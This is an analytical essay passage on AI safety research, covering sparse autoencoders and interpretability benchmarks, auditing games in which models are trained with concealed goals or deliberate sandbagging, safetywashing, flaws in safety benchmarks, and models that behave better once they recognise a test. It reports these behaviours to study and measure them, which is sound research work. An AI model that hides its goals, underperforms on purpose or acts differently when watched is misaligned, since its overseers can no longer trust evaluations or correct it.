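A typical experiment gives a language model the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model usually completes with "Mary". The researcher replaces the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on a different sentence and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that part probably helps to produce the answer. A student can do this in minutes, without labelled data or a leaderboard.

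The results were also easy to look at. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, and his colleagues published much of the early work as long illustrated articles on the web, where readers could see which images made a neuron respond. The researchers did not have to persuade a conference reviewer that this counted as progress. In 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer, because researchers had amplified the model's internal representation of the bridge.

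Newcomers could also use shared software, including a library for training the field's most popular tool and a website, Neuronpedia, for browsing the results. One of the 2025 benchmarks, SAEBench, came from this open community. Four of its 15 authors described themselves as independent, and the work was part of MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers.

The evidence for these causes is indirect, because it covers what was available to newcomers rather than the reasons they gave for joining. Capable open language models also became common in 2023, which would have helped any field that studied them.

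### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023 and 2024 much of the field gathered around one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It addresses a basic difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE tries to separate them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

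1. Researchers run text through a language model and record its activations at one layer. These form a list of numbers, *x*.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry in *h* is called a latent.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents, as *x̂* = *W*ₔ*h* + *b*ₔ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is *λ* times the sum of the latents.
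5. Another language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a label for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

The second term in step 4 keeps most latents at zero. If *λ* is 0.5, a latent with a value of 2 adds 1 to the total, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 1. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active latents at a time, out of thousands or even a million.

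The method appeals to safety researchers because they don't have to say in advance which concepts to look for. If a model had a concept of deceiving its users, that concept might turn up as a latent even if no one had searched for it.

Researchers could score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how accurately it rebuilt the activations with a given number of active latents. The score required no labels, and during 2024 researchers competed to improve it and proposed many new designs that did. But it came into use with SAEs, so it can't explain why people had joined interpretability before 2023.

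Researchers also did not know whether a better score meant a better understanding of the model. In principle, an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct activations perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, without explaining anything about the model. The sparsity penalty can also distort ordinary concepts. Every pig is a mammal, but an SAE can activate one fewer latent by using only "pig" for pigs and keeping "mammal" for other mammals. A researcher who relied on the "mammal" latent to identify mammals would then miss pigs.

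### Three benchmarks in 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs were useful in practice for detecting a concept in a text and for steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about the concept. The 500 concepts came from the labels of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its Gemma 2 models, so each concept supposedly had an SAE latent. For the competing methods, a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept.

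The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

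| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

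Asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than an SAE did. The best method for detecting a concept took the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracted the average on texts without it. A classifier that only counted words also beat the SAEs at detection, though this may be partly because a language model wrote the texts and used telltale words.

In the last row, Wu and colleagues chose latents by their behaviour instead of by their labels, and the SAEs nearly caught up on detection. This suggests that bad labels caused much of the trouble with detection, and Wu and colleagues accept that labels were partly responsible. However, the better selection did not improve steering.

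Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. When they used their own supervised method to choose and label latents, SAEs scored close to LoRA on AxBench. This is a large improvement, although LoRA itself scored well below prompting in the original results. Supervision also removes some of the original appeal of SAEs, since someone has to know which concept to look for.

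SAEBench tested the score that SAE researchers had been competing on. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models and compared them on eight measures. In one test, they tried to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. In another, they tried to remove the gender information that a classifier of people's professions had wrongly learned to rely on, by switching off a few latents.

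The old score predicted the other measures poorly. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was worse than its main rivals at rebuilding activations but did best on five of the eight measures. Larger SAEs usually rebuilt activations better and had better labels, but in most designs their concepts were harder to separate. Methods without SAEs did better than SAEs on several of the tasks.

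Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the eight measures into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They acknowledged that some measures were noisy, and that one design's advantage at removing gender information disappeared on the smaller model. By May 2026, researchers were also studying the measures themselves, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, came closest to the common task framework. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has public training data, a private test set and two leaderboards. One leaderboard is for finding a circuit, the part of a network that does a particular task. The researchers disable everything outside the proposed circuit and calculate

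faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and average the distance from 1, so zero is the best score. On the Mary and John task, random circuits scored about 0.7, while a method that efficiently estimates the importance of each connection scored between 0.01 and 0.04.

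The other leaderboard is for finding where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher has found the right place, replacing what is there with the value stored for 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

SAEs did poorly here as well. On school science questions, with the smaller Gemma model, swapping SAE latents produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time, averaged over the network's layers. Swapping plain neurons did so 82 per cent of the time, and a method trained for the purpose 88 per cent. On addition, none of the three exceeded 33 per cent with that model. The methods may have failed to find the carried digit, or the model may not add the way people do.

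Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field, and the circuit results support that view. The benchmark also attracted competitors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by discarding parts of the network whose contribution was unstable. Non-linear methods brought substantial gains on the other leaderboard.

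### How research groups changed course

In spring 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs. They had helped popularise the method and released the SAEs that AxBench tested. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already beat simple alternatives at some useful task.

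The team tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it but did distinctly worse on the new data, and retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

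The SAEs did reveal a flaw in the training data, where harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

Smith and colleagues said that their own experiment alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited the AxBench results and failed attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models, and suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The negative results are less independent than they look, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. But both were criticising a method they had spent much of their own time on.

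Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-request experiment was not a good test of SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not give a more reliable classifier. He argued that the result was better evidence about where interpretability helps at all. He seems right about this one experiment, since a probe trained on labelled examples of harmful requests is well suited to finding more of them. Nanda replied that many disappointments together had changed his mind, and that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as valuable as people had hoped.

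In December 2025 the DeepMind team drew general advice from this experience. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a long-term goal. They recommend trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only if those fail. They still see a place for work led by curiosity, but suggest limiting its time, to about two weeks in their own case, and then looking for a task to check any insight. They think they would have learned much more in 2024 if they had done this instead of improving the rebuilding score.

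Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to rule out side effects of altering the activations.

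They also warn that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector could do very well on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies more carefully. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, goes further, arguing that pursuing higher scores on such tasks will crowd out understanding.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers take the pragmatic approach. If Wiblin's "hundreds" is about right, this is a substantial minority of the field. So people seem to have joined interpretability because they could make progress with few resources and see the results, even without an agreed benchmark. Some of them later changed direction, partly because of tests against simple baselines. Nanda and colleagues also point to more capable models, whose behaviour gave them better problems to study.

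### Auditing games

One proxy task that Nanda and colleagues recommend is an auditing game, which Marks and colleagues reported in March 2025. Some researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model, and others tried to discover it. The goal was to do whatever the reward models used in learning from human feedback would score highly. The model could state this goal but normally concealed it.

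The organisers of an auditing game know the right answer because they built the flaw into the model, an advantage that the SAE benchmarks mostly lack. Players can look inside the model or just talk to it, so the game compares very different methods on the same task. SAEs proved useful for extracting the hidden goal, but so did searching the training data by meaning, which doesn't require looking inside the model. The training data included documents that more or less stated what was wrong with the model, so anyone who found one had most of the answer. An outside auditor without the data would have had a harder task.

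People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, therefore proposes having AI agents play instead. Researchers can run an agent many times with different tools and compare how often it wins. In Anthropic's first trials, interpretability tools and searching the training data seemed to help most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment.

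Repetition matters because small improvements are hard to detect. If a new tool raises the win rate from 50 to 60 per cent, it takes about 190 runs with the tool and 190 without it for the difference to be statistically significant. But runs on one model show only how well the tool works on that model. In August 2025 Marks had just one high-quality model for open-ended audits, and his colleagues had used it both to improve their agents and to test them.

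Building more test models took a lot of work. Marks estimated that the first had taken one person eight to twelve months, and that a similar one would now take between six weeks and three months. Fabien Roger, replying to Marks, thought that building these models was most of the value, because a given method usually finds a particular hidden goal either almost every time or hardly ever. If so, a few good test models would be more useful than a precise win rate. Other researchers doubted that such a score should guide the field at all.

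In December 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* applied auditing games to models that deliberately do badly on tests. Marks also wants games based on faults that arose by accident, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, because tools that find implanted goals may not find real ones.

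## What safety benchmarks miss, and which problems they leave out

Marks's worry about implanted goals concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is named after. A safety benchmark without construct validity can still attract many researchers, because they can compete for a higher score whatever the benchmark measures. Even a benchmark that does measure safety can cause a problem if it draws researchers away from important questions that nobody knows how to score.

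### Separating safety from general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks follow general ability. Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, and Woodside had wanted researchers to keep safety separate from general ability. Safetywashing means presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its better score on a safety test, even though larger models do better on almost any test.

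Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the rescaled scores.
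4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

Here is an invented example with five models and only two tests of ability.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.9 | 30 | 55 |
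| B | 30 | 60 | −0.6 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 1.3 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 1.7 | 75 | 50 |

Model A's maths score is 30 points below the average of 50. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of 24.5 gives a rescaled score of −1.22. Its rescaled reading score is −1.41. When there are just two tests and their scores rise together, the analysis gives them equal weight, and the capability score is the sum of the rescaled scores divided by √2. For A this is −1.9.

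The rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that B and C swap places, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On resisting jailbreaks, B does best and E worst, *S* is 26, and the correlation is −0.3. A company that replaced C with E could announce that truthfulness had risen from 40 to 75, but anyone who had seen the maths and reading scores would have expected a large rise.

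### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, so Ren and colleagues thought that a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to ability measured little new. They counted any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
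| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that the public prefers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
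| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability. These included ETHICS, which Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, had helped create. The results were hard to predict. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they behaved no better in text-adventure games and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Scores on early tests of robustness to altered text correlated with capability, but scores on jailbreak tests did not.

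The standard robustness score for images also passed the correlation test. Among vision models with adversarial training, accuracy on images with small, deliberately chosen changes had a correlation of −41.8 per cent with ordinary accuracy. But Gilmer and colleagues had found hardly any real attacker who was limited to such changes. A benchmark can therefore be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of safety in practice. Scores assigned by coin toss would usually have a low correlation with capability too, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

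They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Better still, the metric should leave capability out, as calibration does in their example. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Suppose one model always claims to be 60 per cent sure and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another always claims to be 95 per cent sure and is right 90 per cent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated even though it is right less often, and the second is slightly overconfident.

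The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus the product of accuracy and the error rate. The first model scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second scores 0.0025 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0925. The second model is overconfident but scores better because it is more accurate. On a measure based only on the gap, the first model would rank higher. Among the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with the Brier score but only 20.1 per cent with the measure based on the gap.

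### Objections to the test

A property can matter for safety and still improve with capability. An agent that understands instructions better will probably delete the wrong files less often, which makes its owner safer. Ren and colleagues accept this and agree that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, but they argue that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else.

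This is reasonable advice about priorities, but it is a different claim from saying the benchmark doesn't measure safety. The advice also depends on how fast the problem is going away, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. If the best of 26 models fails 9 per cent of the time, the worst fails 10 per cent, and the rest fall between them in order of capability, the correlation is 100 per cent even though the problem is far from solved. Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply scores rise, though their headline figures are the correlations.

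Ren and colleagues' verdict on scalable oversight seems too harsh. They showed that more capable models do better on QuALITY, which is unsurprising for a reading test. Bowman's team had used QuALITY for another purpose, to compare people using a chatbot with the chatbot alone. Both sides of that comparison use the same model, so a better model doesn't automatically improve the result. Ren and colleagues answer that norms about how to use a benchmark don't last once it becomes popular. They cite research on blurred and otherwise damaged images, where researchers first used a metric that adjusted for ordinary accuracy and later drifted to metrics that did not.

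The correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Discrim-Eval's 33 per cent runs from about −8 to 64 per cent, and the interval around Chatbot Arena's 62 per cent runs from about 30 to 82. Both intervals should be wider if models from the same company resemble each other. The very high and very low correlations are fairly reliable, but the order of those in the middle could easily change.

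### Newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar analysis of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by averaging scores on two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA, rather than extracting a common factor from many tests.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say whether they are unsafe. Its official metric, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

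F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

About 53 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on the metric, as with calibration. Models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records they correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. By choosing the metric, a researcher could report either that the benchmark measures capability or that it doesn't.

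The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first out of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it wrongly labelled 96 per cent of safe records unsafe. AgentHarm counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails, so a weak model may score well because it is incompetent.

As Ren's team had found, resistance to jailbreaks did not depend much on capability. The correlation was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 when Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 41. In invented scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. This correlation weakened to −0.16 in the larger group, but we can't tell from the data whether the change was real.

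Wang and colleagues' most useful finding may be how unstable such figures are. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They ran each model only once per benchmark and planned some of the work after seeing earlier results, so they call all of it exploratory.

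Some safety scores have fallen as models have advanced. *DeepSight* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing models, includes a measure of how hard it is to get a model to behave manipulatively. GPT-4o and two other models released between May 2024 and January 2025 scored 30 to 33 per cent. Most models from mid-to-late 2025 scored between 1 and 5 per cent, though scores partly recovered in December. The decline coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which did worse on this measure. Comparing models by release date doesn't separate the effect of capability from everything else that changed, but the decline is a clear counterexample to the idea that safety improves automatically as models advance.

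### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked for faults in how researchers design safety benchmarks. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language and fairness, along with preprints, for papers that mentioned benchmarks and terms such as safety, alignment, bias or privacy. They read the results by hand and classified benchmarks until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 to be sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the classification.

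| What the benchmarks do | Number of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Make no distinction between mild and severe harm | 174 | 83% |
| Test only risks that people already know and have defined | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Do not spell out which risks they cover | 138 | 66% |
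| Do not base their definitions on an outside standard or framework | 131 | 62% |

Only two of the 210 benchmarks tested for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Of the 36 that graded harm by severity, 14 included a principled reason for the grades.

These percentages apply to the 210 benchmarks and may not hold for all safety benchmarks, because Yu and colleagues stopped collecting when they had enough variety and did not draw a random sample. They describe the counts as indicating trends. Their definition of safety is very broad, so the total includes many tests of bias and privacy. Some of the faults are unavoidable in any benchmark. A fixed dataset can't reveal a new danger, but it lets a student compare a new method with last year's.

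Yu and colleagues' more damaging point is that similar pass rates can correspond to very different rates of failure in use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 81 per cent of requests for sexual content and 85 per cent of requests involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5.9 per cent of queries were sexual and 0.8 per cent were about violence or extremism. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of queries gives 1.15 per cent for sexual content and 0.12 per cent for violence or extremism, nearly a tenfold difference. (The paper's main table swaps these two categories, but the appendix lists them correctly.) The calculation is rough, since it assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's and ignores how much harm each answer does.

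They also built an example of a better benchmark, on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In conversations about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This is a more realistic measure of risk, and a regulator might want to know it, but it is a poor target for a researcher choosing a problem because the score depends heavily on a company's market share, which no new method can change.

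### When the model recognises the test

Apart from these faults, models may behave differently in tests than in use. Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests this, because the model misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested.

Suppose a model behaves badly 8 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 per cent. If the next version recognises 99 per cent, the rate falls to 0.08 per cent. The developer could report a tenfold improvement even though the model's behaviour outside tests hadn't changed.

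Keeping the test questions private doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before. More capable models are probably better at this, so a safety score could rise with capability for this reason as well. Ren's method would reveal the correlation, but not whether the models had become safer or just better at spotting tests. Measures such as MMLU don't have quite the same problem, since a model that recognises an exam still has to answer correctly.

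### Working where the light is

Some critics think the most important alignment problems can't be benchmarked yet, so better benchmarks would not satisfy them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, put this view bluntly at the end of 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most of the field to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

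His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and gets some small results. He feels he is making progress, and funders can see the results, so he stays. After many such cases, most people left in the field work on easier problems, even if nobody decided that those mattered more.

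He adds that people avoid hard problems without noticing. Another invented researcher, Carol, realises that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that no feedback can be trusted. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without feedback, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that the easier version will at least help with near-term systems.

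Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. He thinks student effective altruism clubs have mostly brought in fairly typical science undergraduates, but the hard problems need roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He would recruit people with that level of skill and give them a community largely separate from the existing field.

The selection argument is persuasive up to a point, and it fits what Gates's interviewees said about wanting a more specific question before considering alignment. But, as Wentworth admits, selection would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones. He mostly assumes they are the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The story about Carol is harder to test because he expects people to find some justification for their choice, so even a good reason can look like an excuse.

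His remedy also faces the difficulty he describes. He says physicists quickly see ways to approach the hard problems, but he relies on his own judgement of whether those approaches are promising. A physicist who feels she is making progress will stay in the field for the same reason as Bob. Without some way to check results, nobody can easily tell whether she is making progress on the hard problems or has turned to another easier one.

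### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, divided safety problems differently in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't release a system until it seems solved. An illegible problem is so obscure or easy to overlook that they may release the system before it is solved.

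Dai argues that work on a legible problem can therefore do harm. If leaders are waiting for a solution before they release a system, finding it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they haven't noticed. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution to that one too. His examples of illegible problems include the danger that AI systems that coordinate very well will concentrate power, and the possibility that AI systems will be too bad at philosophy to help with safety research.

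A problem can be legible without a score, but a benchmark is one of the best ways to make it legible. By Dai's reasoning, the researcher who builds the first convincing test of an overlooked danger does a lot of good, but the many who then compete to improve the score may do harm. Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for nearly the opposite from benchmarks.

The argument depends on leaders delaying release until obvious problems are solved, and a commenter on the post doubted that they would. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders release systems despite obvious problems, solving those problems makes the systems safer without bringing the release forward. The same commenter suggested that legible problems might be the more important ones, and that Dai could be sending scarce researchers after questions that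 people neglect for good reason.

Another commenter worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave learning from human feedback as the main example. Dai summarised Christiano as defending that work on the grounds that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve a less legible one. Dai doubted how far this was true of human feedback, but the argument weakens any general rule against working on legible problems.

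### Whether alignment should have a number

Marks takes almost the opposite view. He thinks alignment suffers because its researchers can't say what counts as progress. People who design network architectures judge progress by an agreed measure of how well a model predicts text after a given amount of computation. They could game it, but they mostly don't. Without such a measure, alignment researchers have to argue about which approaches are working, newcomers don't know what to do, and a few prominent people end up steering the field. He hopes that auditing games played by AI agents can provide a measure for at least one part of alignment and make it what he calls a "numbers-go-up" science.

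Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that this phrase is a contradiction. He argued that great advances bring new concepts, which people can't measure on a scale designed with the old ones. If physicists had settled on a metric after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later. Ngo thought newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and he wanted them to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else rather than optimise someone else's measure.

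Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. The physicists of 1945 proved that they understood the atom by building a far more powerful bomb than earlier physicists had thought possible. This example is a good answer to the claim that measurement and understanding are opposed, but it is weaker support for a shared metric. The physicists already understood the atom before they tested that understanding with a bomb, and Ngo was asking how researchers would reach such an understanding. Marks accepted that researchers often can't tell in advance which problem an insight will solve, but thought it even better when they can.

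He also said that he didn't hold the position Ngo was attacking. He agreed with Ngo that bad metrics are worse than none, and had complained to colleagues about badly chosen problems. He was defending one metric, which he thought had the right form but was not ready to use. Both men disagree with Duan, who thought that even bad safety benchmarks were probably better than none.

Ryan Greenblatt liked the proposal but raised what may be the most serious practical doubt about it. Today's models are bad at concealing a secret aim consistently, so an auditor can often expose one just by questioning the model in clever ways. He didn't expect this to work on the systems that worried him most, so researchers might spend years improving tools for a kind of model that stops mattering.

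Some of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could check whether tools that win auditing games also find faults that arose by accident. They could follow people who worked on problems that no benchmark scores and see whether independent experts later used the results. There is also a growing record of whether companies delay releases over known problems.

The rest is mainly a judgement about how much partial progress is worth. Improving a score on today's models could be very valuable if the dangerous systems resemble current ones, but may be nearly worthless if a superintelligent system is likely to arrive soon and fail in ways that nobody has yet described. Marks and Ngo also differ over whether alignment researchers understand enough to choose a good metric, and no experiment will settle that quickly. Wentworth's and Ngo's arguments seem strongest against making everyone work on scored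 problems, which Marks didn't propose.

### Giving the scored problems to machines

Two 2026 studies from Anthropic may change what is at stake. In the earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and did better than human researchers. Wen and colleagues say alignment work is limited mainly by a shortage of researchers, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

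In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this to ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. They chose these partly because public benchmarks already measured many such failures. Agents running on Claude devised training methods and data, tested them, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model being trained less capable.

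Anthropic reports that the agents improved the scores for all ten failures without reducing capability. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the targeted gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on, and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

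The check on capability means the usual charge of safetywashing doesn't apply, since the agents changed how a model was trained rather than just using a better one. But all of these results are test scores, and such tests have the faults that Yu's team found. Unseen benchmarks guard against methods that fit only the original questions, but a model trained to behave well in tests might still behave differently outside them. A factor of 4.7 in size is also only slightly more than two doublings, which is a short step if the aim is to align systems far beyond today's.

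The comparison with people also needs care, because the agents worked by trying an idea, reading the score and trying again, which a machine can do many more times than a person. That advantage would shrink or disappear on a problem where each attempt takes months, or where nobody can tell whether an attempt has worked. Anthropic was also assessing its own model on a task that matters to its business, so a replication by outsiders would be very useful.

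If the results hold up, they weaken one of the best arguments for putting people on scored problems, that only a large community could make all the small improvements. Human researchers would then be more useful on work where the agents have no score to follow, such as noticing new dangers, turning vague worries into tests, or checking whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Wentworth and Dai could welcome this division of labour, though Dai would have reason to fear that faster progress on legible problems would also lead to faster releases.

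Automated research could also make benchmarks less attractive to newcomers. A student could take up ImageNet or AgentDojo because a clever idea and a few weeks' work might produce a better score and a paper. If an AI agent can find the same improvement overnight, a better score will no longer be enough to start a career.

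## How much research is now about safety, and what else drew researchers in

Automated researchers would be entering a field that has only recently become crowded. A count published in July 2026 found 9 safety papers among the 2,701 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted in 2019. It covers all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't taken place yet. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract and assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

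| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
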